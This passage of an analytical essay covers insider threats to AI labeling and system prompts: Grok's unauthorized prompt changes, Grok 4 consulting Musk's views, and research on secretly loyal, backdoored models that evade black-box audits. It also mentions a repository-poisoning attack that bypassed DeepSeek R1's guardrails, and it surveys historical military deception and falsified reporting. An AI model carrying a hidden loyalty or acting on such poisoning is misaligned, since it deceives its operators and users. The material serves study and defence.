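Some of these workers use AI to do their work for them. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models and that several lost their jobs for this. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), internal documents show that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit their staff for such AI use.

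Annotators can undermine the protection that voting provides just by taking a shortcut, without intending sabotage. Suppose two of the hospital's three annotators secretly paste each visit into the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time. They always agree, so the third vote never matters, and the error rate rises from 2.8% to 10%. Anyone who can influence that chatbot's answers about one kind of patient also controls the labels for those patients, even without working for the supplier.

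Poor working conditions can have a similar effect. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. If such conditions reduced the annotators' accuracy from 90% to 80%, honest mistakes would affect 10.4% of the hospital's labels. The share affected by the hostile annotator would grow from 0.24% to 0.38%, and those labels would be harder to find among so many honest mistakes.

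Suppliers can respond by watching their workers more closely, which causes disputes. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (October 2026) covered an accusation that Scale AI, a large labeling company, had spied on its AI trainers. Watching annotators mainly protects against the insiders with the least influence, and it does little about a harmful guideline that all of them follow correctly.

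None of these accounts shows that a hostile insider corrupted labels at a major laboratory. The contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs over shortcuts, and the real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe came from outside. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that insiders haven't tried, because a few hundred deliberate errors look much like accidental ones.

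### Unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions

However, insiders have changed the instructions of a major chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's behavior depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before it answers. Changes to the prompt take effect without new training.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. According to the technology news site eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.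 The employee had seen negative posts on X, Musk's social network, and "thought it would help."

If this account is right, the employee meant to serve xAI but misjudged what the company wanted, so xAI lost objective coherence without a hostile insider. The instruction conflicted with xAI's stated aim of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and the company's review failed to catch it.

The second change was more suspicious. Early on May 14, 2025, Grok began telling X users about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about a baseball player's salary or the names of a streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had altered the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its policies. Both Engadget and Bloomberg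 Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) report xAI's statement that the change had circumvented its review process.

That suggests someone meant to make the change, but it doesn't establish why. xAI named nobody. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* lists a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possible explanations, but says it is unclear which is correct. The public evidence comes mainly from the company, which had an interest in blaming one person rather than its own controls or management.

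Both changes were also crude. In February anyone could read the instruction, and in May Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about sports. An instruction that slightly altered answers only to questions on the subject would have attracted less attention, so the known cases are probably not typical of what a careful insider would do.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. In July, Grok made antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that this time xAI blamed a faulty software update, not an employee. But Willison, who writes a technology blog, noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. xAI was updating that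 history by hand, and publishing prompts protects users only if the published version matches the one in use.

### When an executive changes the target

An executive may not need to bypass any controls. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the different system prompts xAI had written over time. In June 2025, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence and promised to fix it. By July 6, the prompt told Grok to be "politically incorrect." In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but it now said the left had been associated with more incidents.

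By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to more than half of the questions to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. Short instructions gave even the head of the company only partial control over the result. xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral.

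Whether this was an attack on xAI's objectives depends on what those objectives were. The company says Grok is committed to political neutrality, and by that standard the instructions reduced objective coherence. Musk and his supporters thought Grok had been too "woke," so they could describe the same instructions as a correction. Musk also had the authority to set the company's goals, unlike the employees who changed the prompt in February and May. It is hard to call someone an insider threat for using authority the organization gave them, even if the public would object to the result.

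The clearer danger is an executive who tells the board or the public one thing and has the system do another. Banerjee and Aarne mention Enron, the blood-testing company Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what powerful people can do without accountability. None of these frauds was an attack on AI, so they support the general point about weak oversight better than they support any estimate of how often executives would misuse a model.

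### Obstruction that looks like diligence

Insiders can also damage an organization's objectives by preventing it from correcting them. The Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency during the Second World War, wrote the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) to advise ordinary people on how to disrupt an enemy's organizations. Its section on meetings and management recommends insisting that everything go through official channels, referring matters to committees of at least five people "for further study," and raising irrelevant issues. It also recommends haggling over the exact wording of minutes and resolutions, and reopening questions that the previous meeting settled.

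An insider can do everything on the list without making a false statement or breaking a rule, and a conscientious employee might do any of it too. One data scientist in the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues kept revising label definitions with a vet to try to get them right. A saboteur could make as many revisions to make the definitions worse, and the meeting minutes would not show the difference.

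An insider who delays a correction can do more damage than a junior insider who actively sabotages the work. Suppose the hospital's supplier labels 10,000 visits a week and a nurse discovers the faulty guideline about chest pain. An insider on the committee that approves guidelines makes the correction take 12 weeks instead of two. During the extra ten weeks, the annotators produce another 4,860 wrong labels. The hostile annotator, at about 24 a week, would need almost four years to produce as many.

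The manual is evidence of what the OSS thought would work, but it reports no results. Its fame doesn't show that anyone used its advice on meetings to slow down an enemy organization. Such an effect would be difficult to measure, because an investigator would have to know how slow the committee would have been without a saboteur. An organization that treated every request for further study as suspicious would discourage the people most likely to notice a bad metric.

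### Hidden loyalties

An insider may want a system to keep serving someone's interests after the insider loses access to it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as a model's tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, instilled intentionally and unknown to the model's operators, auditors and users. Researchers call the favored person or group the principal.

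Secret loyalties vary in when they take effect and in how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. The hospital backdoor described earlier, triggered by a clinic's name, would be a narrow loyalty. A system with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help the clinic's owner in every task it performs, including ways the attacker hadn't thought of.

Current methods can produce narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built experimental models that favored one politician under limited conditions. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty, but monitoring the training data revealed poisoned examples. Whether anyone can build a broad loyalty is still an open question in the research agenda.

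Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a secretly loyal AI could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker trains in the intended loyalty, the model hides it, and the model has enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research, because these systems could handle the difficult technical work and pass the loyalty on to their successors. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and governments with covert access to the laboratories.

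*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper, cites Grok 4 in support of its argument. In July 2025, users found that the deployed model looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior, called it unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The paper accepts that the behavior may have been an accident. The incident therefore shows that a commercial model can favor one person without users being told, but it is not evidence that an insider arranged it.

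In a comment on Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, one reader disputes that secret loyalties are a new kind of threat. The reader argues that a secretly loyal model has simply learned to change its persona under certain conditions, which earlier research had already shown to be easy. If so, existing research on backdoors covers much of the problem. The objection is stronger for narrow loyalties than for a model that decides for itself how to help its principal.

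Attackers also face several difficulties. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker has to give the model one specific goal and be confident that it worked, which developers themselves haven't reliably managed to do. Tampering leaves traces in data and logs, and the risk of losing their careers and freedom can deter people. If the model takes orders from its principal, it needs a way to recognize that person, and auditors can exploit this by posing as the principal. Banerjee adds that the loyalty must survive any later training by honest staff.

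Defenders may also be able to test for likely principals one at a time. Banerjee estimates that a leading model has about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and AI executives, and 500 to 2,000 if all insiders with access to training are included. The hospital's list would be harder to manage, because any clinic, drug company, insurer or doctor who could profit from the order of the waiting list might be a principal, and an auditor would not recognize most of their names.

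Banerjee and Aarne don't consider criminals who want money a leading threat, because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better than subverting a frontier model. That reasoning may not apply to ordinary organizations. A clinic that wants its patients seen sooner would need to change only one system and would profit directly.

Finding a loyalty doesn't identify who is responsible for it. A model may favor its maker's chief executive because they are prominent in its training data, or because agreeing with them happened to earn good scores. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that if such accidents are common, they will give deliberate attackers some cover. A loyalty that seems designed to escape detection would be more incriminating, but investigators would still need the data or change records to connect it to a person.

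## How deception steers a decision process

An opponent without an insider can still influence an organization's decisions by controlling the information behind them. Soviet researchers began developing a theory of how to do this, called reflexive control, in the early 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre, its leading theorist, defined it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, adds that the target has to make the decision independently, while the opponent hides that it wants that decision.

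The deceiver has to know how the target judges information in order to supply convincing reasons. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military theorist writing in 1995, called the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to judge which reports are true and useful the target's "filter." The deceiver looks for the filter's weakest point. For example, a commander who distrusts deserters but trusts aerial photographs will be easier to fool with dummy tanks than with a false deserter.

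### Degrees of reflex

Leonenko also used the term "degree of reflex" for how far each side takes the other's thinking into account. Suppose army A has to send a convoy to a town by a short north road or a longer south road, and army B can block only one of them. B's barracks are on the south road, so B will block that road if it doesn't think about A's plans.

At degree 0, A ignores B and takes the north road because it is shorter. At degree 1, A considers what B will do but assumes that B isn't thinking about A. A expects B to stay near its barracks, so it again takes the north road. At degree 2, A assumes that B is at degree 1, expects A to take the shorter road, and will block it, so A goes south.

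| A's degree of reflex | A's road | If B ignores A and blocks the south road | If B expects A to take the shorter road and blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | Gets through | Blocked |
| 1 | North | Gets through | Blocked |
| 2 | South | Blocked | Gets through |

The side with the highest degree of reflex doesn't always have the best chance of winning, although Thomas writes that it does. If B never thinks about A, the degree-2 convoy drives into the roadblock, while a convoy whose commander gave B no thought gets through. A has to know how B reasons, because overestimating B can do as much harm as underestimating it.

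In reflexive control, A influences B's choice as well as predicting it. A could order fuel for delivery along the north road, where B's scouts will notice it. B then has a good reason to block the north road, and A sends the convoy south. The trick fails if B suspects that A wanted the scouts to see the fuel.

### Ionov's four methods

Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about controlling the enemy in the 1970s, when no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term "reflexive control." In 1995, he published a checklist for commanders with four groups of methods. One group, "power pressure," includes ultimatums, weapons tests, higher alert levels and limited strikes. Another gives the enemy false information about the situation through mock installations, hidden strength and documents "lost" on purpose. A third changes how much time the enemy has to decide, for example through an unexpected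 attack meant to force a hasty choice.

The fourth method, influencing the enemy's decision-making algorithm, comes closest to an attack on an organization's objectives. The algorithm is the enemy's usual way of turning information into decisions, with or without a computer. Ionov suggests tactics such as repeatedly holding exercises that seem to follow routine plans, publishing a distorted military doctrine, passing on false background data, and striking key people or parts of the enemy's control system.

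Two cases in the U.S. Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), show that repetition can change how people interpret evidence. In early 1942, Germany jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on atmospheric conditions. German warships then escaped from the French port of Brest under cover of the jamming. Before attacking Israel in 1973, Egypt mobilized its reservists 23 times without going to war. Over the same year, one source repeatedly warned of attacks on specific dates that passed without one, and nobody believed the source when it finally gave the right date.

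Israel's analysts didn't need to be careless to make this mistake. A standard formula for estimating probabilities from a few cases, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that something will happen next time as:

(times it has happened + 1) / (number of occasions + 2)

This formula puts the chance of war at 1/2 before the first mobilization and at 1/25, or 4%, after 23 mobilizations without a war. Each quiet mobilization served as an example correctly labeled "no attack." The formula assumes that the next mobilization is like the earlier ones, and Egypt controlled whether that was true.

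A false report usually misleads its target about one event. Deceiving the target about how to interpret reports is more dangerous because the target may then dismiss a true report.

### Leonenko on computers

Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control harder. They process data and calculate options quickly and accurately, so they can help an opponent see through a deception. In the convoy example, B's computer might detect that A had ordered far too little fuel for a convoy of that size.

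But Leonenko also saw new opportunities for the deceiver. A computer lacks human intuition, so it may accept a picture that an experienced officer would find odd. Armies could now act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. Leonenko called these systems "impassive" because they don't perceive the things a person would react to. Thomas gives the example of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, who fooled NATO's sensors with fake targets, which NATO then attacked.

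Whether computers help the defender or the deceiver depends partly on where their data comes from. Suppose a decoy has a 20% chance of fooling any one sensor. If three sensors fail independently, the chance that it fools all of them is only 0.8%, and when it fools at least one, a computer that compares their reports will usually find a disagreement. If all three look for the same heat signature, a decoy that fools one fools the others, so the chance that it fools all three is still 20%. The computer then reports that three sensors agree, which may make its operators more confident than a single report would. Leonenko wrote decades before armies began using AI to advise commanders, but this problem doesn't depend on how advanced the computer is.

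### Planning backward from an action

American doctrine has a more practical method for choosing what the enemy should see. The U.S. Marine Corps' manual *Deception* (2024) describes deception as unfolding in the order "see-think-do," while its planners work in the order "do-think-see." In the manual's example, a commander wants an advantage in an attack on an enemy line. The planners work through five questions:

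| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What should the enemy do? | Keep its reserve force where it is from the third to the sixth day |
| Who can order that? | The fictional Colonel Doe, who commands the reserve |
| What would Doe have to think? | That there is no immediate threat, so the reserve can stay put |
| What would Doe have to see? | No forces near the line that seem ready to attack |
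| What must the planners do? | Camouflage the tanks that are waiting there |

Starting with the action matters because the same belief can lead to different actions. If planners only try to convince an enemy that an attack is coming, the enemy might retreat, bring up reinforcements or attack first. The U.S. Army manual therefore requires that a deception plan produce a specific enemy decision, and warns that an enemy who believes a false threat may act unpredictably.

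Planners also have to trace the route from the evidence to the decision maker. The Army calls this route a conduit, and a filter is any point on it where someone combines, summarizes or biases the information. This differs from Leonenko's filter, which is in the commander's mind. Planners also have to allow time for each step. If enemy analysts need two days to interpret a signal, their commander one day to decide and the troops another to move, the signal has to appear four days before the deceiver needs the result.

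Planners in both traditions start from the decision they want the other side to make and try to learn how it reasons. But the American manuals set narrower limits. They require a named target, an action and a time, and the Marine Corps manual says that US policy prohibits deception aimed at Congress, the American public or international media. Russian theorists also apply reflexive control to negotiations, arms races and domestic politics.

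### Why deceivers reinforce what people already believe

In the late 1970s, the CIA's Office of Research and Development had little expertise in deception, so it hired consultants to study it. According to Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, the consultants' work included case studies and a list of ten maxims based on the experience of deception planners. The Army manual still uses the maxims and cites the study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*.

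The best known is Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to maintain a target's belief than to change it. It is named after a Confederate general in the American Civil War who encouraged his opponent's mistaken belief that the Confederate army was the larger one. The Army manual also applies it to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers expected an invasion near Calais, so they gave the Germans more reasons to expect it there.

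A calculation shows why this is easier. Suppose a general will move the reserves to Calais only when at least 90% sure of a landing there, which means odds of 9 to 1. A general who is already 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, so evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25 is enough. A general who is only 20% sure has odds of 1 to 4 and needs evidence that multiplies them by 36, which is 16 times as strong.

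That calculation assumes perfectly rational generals, but real people tend to interpret new information to fit what they already think. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues from experimental psychology and historical evidence that deception seldom fails when it exploits the target's preconceptions. Security leaks therefore do less damage than a deceiver might fear, because the target can often reconcile the leaked information with the false picture.

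The historical evidence has limits. Researchers can study only deceptions that somebody revealed or discovered. Planners may also try to change a belief only when they have no promising belief to reinforce. If so, attempts to change beliefs would fail more often partly because the situations were harder. The Army manual gives only seven examples. Five come from the Second World War, and three of those concern the Normandy landings.

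It is also hard to tell whether reinforcing a belief had any effect. Someone who expects a landing at Calais may well keep troops there without being deceived. According to the manual, when intercepted messages showed German troops still in Norway, the Allies concluded that a related deception had worked. But German commanders might have kept the troops there anyway. When a belief is easiest to reinforce, a deceiver can also most easily take credit for a decision the target would have made regardless.

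### Deceiving an organization about facts or changing its objectives

A false belief can redirect an organization's effort without changing what it wants. In a standard model of decisions, an organization chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

expected value of a = sum over all situations s of P(s) × V(a, s)

P(s) is how likely the organization thinks situation s is, and V(a, s) is how much it values the result of taking action a in that situation. Deception about facts changes P, while changing what the organization cares about changes V. Corrupting a metric replaces V with a number that no longer tracks it.

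In the convoy example, stopping the convoy is worth 1 to army B and missing it is worth 0. B first estimates a 30% chance that A will go north, so it plans to block the south road, with an expected value of 0.7. After B's scouts report the fuel deliveries, B raises its estimate to 80% and moves its troops to the north road, with an expected value of 0.8. B is pursuing the same goal and thinks its prospects have improved, but the convoy is certain to get through.

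A could instead convince B's headquarters that guarding a dam matters more than stopping convoys, which would change V. Or B's headquarters might start judging its troops by how many vehicles they search. The troops would then prefer the busier road even if they knew the convoy was on the other one, much as South Vietnam's coastal patrols moved to waters full of fishing boats.

The two kinds of attack can be hard to separate. Thomas summarizes a list by the American analyst Clifford Reid, who distinguished giving an opponent a false picture from creating a goal for it. Reid's method for creating a goal is to make a threat that a rational opponent has to answer. But the opponent may adopt the new goal only because it serves an older one, such as survival. An organization can therefore get a new operational objective while its stated goal stays the same.

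Deception about facts does not, by definition, directly damage objective coherence. Army B's troops are doing exactly what its stated goal requires, given what B believes. The same was true when British-controlled agents misreported where German V-weapons were landing, because Germany still wanted to hit London.

The damage lasts longer if the false fact gets into a label, a metric or a policy. Suppose a forged public health alert about meningitis leads nurses at the hypothetical hospital to move patients with headaches up the waiting list. The nurses can stop as soon as the hospital discovers the forgery. But if the data team has already relabeled past headache cases as "urgent" and retrained the system, the error will be as hard to undo as an insider's corrupted labels.

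Bruce's definition of deception also includes true information that someone has selected to influence a judgment. Checking whether each report is authentic won't reveal this selection, for the same reason that it won't reveal missing reports.

### How much reflexive control explains

Reflexive control is hard to test because people often identify it after the event. Thomas reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, as a classic example because it led the Soviet Union to spend heavily trying to keep up. But the Soviet spending doesn't show whether the United States intended that result or simply wanted a missile defense.

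Thomas's example from Moscow in October 1993 has a similar problem. Members of parliament were occupying their building in defiance of President Boris Yeltsin. The security services let protesters capture a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation about storming the building and killing the parliament's speaker. Within minutes, the speaker and another leader came out and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard this from an Interior Ministry lieutenant and considers it a success for reflexive control. But the account doesn't establish that the planners expected that reaction, and the broadcast would have looked just as clever if the leaders had surrendered.

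The term has also become very broad. In a later report, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, Thomas (2019) lists about twenty uses, including nuclear deterrence, negotiations and the publication of military doctrine. He also counts an email that tricked supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny into installing a virus, and suggests that a truce in Ukraine may have been another case. A concept that covers all of these gives little guidance about what Russia will do next.

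F. Chausov, a Russian naval officer, proposed measuring a plan's risk as the difference between its expected effectiveness and its worst result against any enemy response. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success if the enemy believes a deception and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The risk is 60 percentage points. If a safer plan has a 60% chance either way, the deception is worth trying only if the enemy is more than 50% likely to believe it. Chausov's measure shows how much a commander could lose, but the commander still has to estimate how likely the enemy is to believe the deception.

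Researchers also disagree about how current the theory is. Kamphuis (2018) cites Keir Giles, a specialist on the Russian military, as saying that Russian sources no longer commonly use the term "reflexive control" and have partly replaced it with "perception management." Thomas's later report counts against this, since it quotes definitions that Russian military authors published between 2011 and 2017. De Kievit (2023), in *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine war*, interprets the 2022 invasion as an attempt to use the theory to win quickly. Russia did not win quickly, so the invasion is little evidence that the theory works. De Kievit also argues from officers' speeches and past operations that Russian authorities still rely on the theory, and the speeches are good evidence that officers take it seriously.

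Thomas defends the study of reflexive control by arguing that Western analysts should examine Russian operations through the concepts Russians use, instead of labels such as "hybrid" warfare. He accepts that Russia doesn't use reflexive control everywhere all the time, but thinks analysts should always consider it. Officers may plan with the theory even if it rarely works, so his argument is a good reason to study it. But it gives weaker support for concluding that any particular Russian action was reflexive control.

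Suspecting deception everywhere also does harm. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had what Bruce calls an exaggerated image of all-pervasive Soviet deception. The CIA spent years suspecting that the defector Yuri Nosenko was part of a Soviet "master plot." After Angleton was forced to retire, many senior officers were so tired of such theories that they resisted new work on Soviet deception in the 1980s.

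Some of that deception was real. The Soviet Union had disguised underground command centers near Moscow as research facilities. A US Air Force group discovered their purpose in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes in ten years of overhead images. With this method, the group didn't have to guess what Soviet planners wanted Americans to think.

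## Falsifying reports of results: the V-weapons and Stuxnet

A deceived organization can still recover if it finds out what its actions achieved. An opponent can prevent this by falsifying reports of the results, and can even cause the organization's own corrections to make its errors worse. British intelligence tried this in 1944 and 1945, when Germany bombarded London with V-1s, small pilotless aircraft packed with explosives, and V-2s, supersonic rockets. In *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, Evans and Delaney (2018) count 2,420 V-1s and 517 V-2s that struck the London area.

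### How the double agents reported the strikes

The German crews launched from France and the Netherlands and couldn't see where their weapons landed. Germany also had no aerial photographs of London taken between January 1941 and September 10, 1944, largely because British fighters were good at intercepting reconnaissance aircraft. It therefore depended heavily on its spies in Britain. MI5, the British security service, had caught nearly all of them and was using many as double agents.

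Masterman (1972), who chaired the committee that oversaw these agents, describes the operation in *The Double-Cross System*. The agents couldn't ignore explosions that everyone around them had heard, and they couldn't freely invent strikes. If a bomb had hit St. Paul's Cathedral, the truth would soon have reached Germany, and an agent who had reported that it hit a cinema in Islington would have lost all credibility.

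R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, described a way around this in a 1978 memoir, which Aygin, Cox and colleagues (2019) quote at length in *Double cross*. A plot of the first 24 hours of V-1 strikes showed Jones that the bombs tended to fall short, with their center near Dulwich in southeast London. He proposed that the agents report the true locations of bombs that had flown farther than usual, but give the times of bombs that had fallen short. Aerial photographs could confirm the locations but not the times.

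Suppose one bomb lands in Dulwich at 10:00 and another in northwest London at 14:00. The agent reports the crater in northwest London but says the bomb exploded at 10:00. If the Germans match this report to the bomb due at 10:00, they will think it flew too far. Any correction they make will shorten the range, and more bombs will fall short of London's crowded center.

Masterman remembered the V-1 reports differently. In his account, the agents exaggerated the number of bombs in the north and west of London and said as little as possible about those in the south and east. Times mattered less because the Germans probably couldn't match them to particular V-1s. But the Germans could calculate exactly when a V-2 would arrive, so the agents began falsifying times when the rockets came in September 1944. They reported real strikes whose average location was central London, but gave them the times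 of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short.

Masterman's account is older; he wrote it as an internal report in 1945. But he says that another department set the policy and worked out the details, while MI5 only provided the agents. Neither account is enough to establish which method the agents used against the V-1.

Germany also received reports from a spy code-named Ostro, whom the British didn't control. His reports were almost entirely false, but the Germans believed them. The British plotted the strikes Ostro reported on a map and used their own agents' reports to move the overall average to where they wanted it. For example, if 10 of Ostro's reports averaged 2 km too far and the British wanted an overall average of 8 km too far, 30 reports from their own agents would have to average 10 km too far.

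Accurate information could do more harm than Ostro's invented reports. According to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985), the Germans also used death notices in London newspapers to work out where V-1s were landing. The average location they calculated was only a mile and a half off, and the authorities cut off this source in July 1944. Evening papers later endangered the deception by printing maps of where bombs had fallen in the London boroughs. According to *'Flying Gas Mains'*, one reason the government kept quiet about the V-2s when they arrived was fear of helping the launch units improve their aim.

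The Germans also tracked some V-1s using radio transmitters on board, which the British didn't know about. The tracking correctly suggested that the bombs were falling short. Jones later saw a captured German map that showed both the radio positions and the agents' reports. According to Aygin and colleagues, someone had written on it that the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio method.

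That was a reasonable judgment, because these people had seemed reliable for years and agreed with one another. But their agreement was very weak evidence, because the British were coordinating what they said. The radio was the only independent source on the map, and the Germans discarded it because it conflicted with the others.

### What biased reports do to a correction

A simple model shows how false reports can move a weapon's aim. Let e be the true average error, with positive numbers for shots that fly too far and negative numbers for shots that fall short. The agents add a bias b, so the crew hears that the error is e + b. After each round, the crew corrects its aim by a fraction k of the reported error:

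new e = e − k × (e + b)

The crew stops correcting its aim when the reported error, e + b, reaches zero. At that point e = −b, so the aim is off by the amount of the bias, in the opposite direction.

In the table, the crew starts exactly on target. The agents report every shot as landing 8 km farther than it did, and the crew corrects half the reported error each time.

| Round | True average | Average the agents report |
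|---|---|---|
| 1 | On target | 8 km too far |
| 2 | 4 km short | 4 km too far |
| 3 | 6 km short | 2 km too far |
| 4 | 7 km short | 1 km too far |
| 5 | 7.5 km short | 0.5 km too far |

The crew's records show its aim improving every round as the real aim gets worse. A more cautious crew, which corrects only a quarter of the reported error, will be 5.5 km short by the fifth round, and its shortfall will also approach 8 km. Any k between 0 and 1 leads to the same shortfall and affects only how quickly the crew approaches it. A crew that ignores the reports has a k of 0 and never changes its aim.

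An honest second source reduces the aiming error. If the crew gives that source a weight w and the remaining weight to the agents' reports, the aim settles at −(1 − w) × b. With equal weights, a bias of 8 km produces an error of 4 km. The comment on the captured map amounted to setting w to zero.

False reports can also succeed without changing where the weapons land. If a weapon already falls 8 km short and the agents add 8 km to every report, the crew hears that it is on target and does not correct the aim.

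### Whether the V-1s moved

The British plan for the V-1 was close to this last case. The official instruction, which Masterman quotes, was mainly to "confirm his belief that he has no need to lengthen his range." The agents could also try to strengthen that belief, in line with Magruder's principle.

The Germans used the agents' reports to map where the V-1s landed. Werrell writes that the V-1s were aimed mainly at Tower Bridge but landed, on average, about four miles south-southeast of it. German plots based on the agents' reports put the average four miles north-northwest of the true one, on target. Masterman describes another captured map, covering two weeks, that put the average near Charing Cross in central London, exactly where the British wanted the Germans to think it was.

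Evans and Delaney nevertheless conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the V-1s fell. They attribute the pattern of strikes to the weapon's technology and cite German missile officers who said they never changed their aiming points during the campaign. The average point of impact across 2,111 strikes was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge. That is less than 4% of the distance flown, and British engineers at the time expected the guidance system alone to cause an error of about 3.5 km.

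Jones had found the center of the V-1 impacts near Dulwich after the first day, and it was still in Dulwich when the main campaign ended, so the deception probably didn't move it. The deception could still have worked by preventing a correction, but only if honest reports would have led the Germans to lengthen the range. The officers' statements suggest they might not have, although Evans and Delaney also mention archival evidence that crews used several aiming points late in the campaign.

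The timing also limits how much credit the official policy deserves. Britain's military chiefs approved the deception early, but the Cabinet rejected it because ministers didn't want responsibility for directing bombs toward particular areas. According to Werrell, statisticians had calculated that moving the average point of impact six miles southeast would reduce casualties by 12,000 a month. Herbert Morrison, the minister for home security, still opposed the plan. The final instruction came only in mid-August, about two weeks before the main attack from France ended on September 1.

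### Whether the V-2s moved

Masterman is much more specific about the V-2, writing that from January 20 to February 17, 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside London. Most V-2s came from around The Hague, to the east, so shortening their range would have moved the impacts in that direction. MI5 told Churchill at the time that it could now conclude "with some certainty" that its agents had caused the shift.

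Aygin and colleagues tested this by applying geographic profiling to the locations of 1,115 V-2 strikes. Police developed this statistical method to estimate where a serial criminal lives from the locations of the crimes. Here, it sorts the strikes into clusters and estimates the center of each. The clustering matters because Germany also fired V-2s at Norwich, about 180 km from London, and an average that includes those strikes is a poor measure of the aim at London.

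Aygin and colleagues conclude that the deception had little or no effect, for two reasons. First, they argue that strikes in the London cluster were too scattered for the deception to have any measurable effect. The strikes had a standard deviation of about 10 km around the center, so 99% fell within 30 km of it. Second, the center of the London strikes showed no clear movement to the east.

Scatter alone is a poor reason. It makes a single rocket unpredictable, but the average of many rockets is much more stable. The standard error of an average, which is the typical amount by which chance moves it, is:

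standard error = standard deviation / √(number of strikes)

The model assigned 679 strikes to the London cluster, so the standard error of the cluster's center is about 0.4 km in each direction. It is 1.7 km for a single week with 34 strikes, and 2.4 km for the difference between two such weeks. A shift of two miles a week for three weeks would be 9.7 km, or about four standard errors. Even with inaccurate rockets, the effect Masterman described could therefore have been detectable, and an eastward shift would have changed how many people lived where the rockets fell.

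The finding that the center didn't move is a better argument, but the method may have hidden some movement. Aygin and colleagues recalculated the center for every 14-day period and recorded no result when no cluster had its center within 10 km of Tower Bridge. Over the whole campaign, the center of the London cluster was already about 10 km east-northeast of the bridge, so the rule could have excluded the periods in which the rockets fell farthest short.

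They also averaged only the strikes inside London, which causes a similar problem. As the aim moves east, more rockets land outside the boundary and drop out of the average. Suppose strikes have a standard deviation of 20 km from east to west, and an analyst counts only those within 24 km of the center of London. If the true average moves 5 km east, the analyst's average will move only about 2 km.

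Masterman's claim can be checked against the official British log of V-2 strikes, which the local history site WRS Online has transcribed. The table uses the map references on the site's pages for January and February 1945 and includes every strike in the four weeks, even distant ones. Positions are relative to the first week.

| Week beginning | Strikes | Mean position | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
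| January 20 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| January 27 | 44 | 7.2 km east | 1.4 km west |
| February 3 | 52 | 8.2 km east | 2.8 km east |
| February 10 | 72 | 11.6 km east | 9.2 km east |

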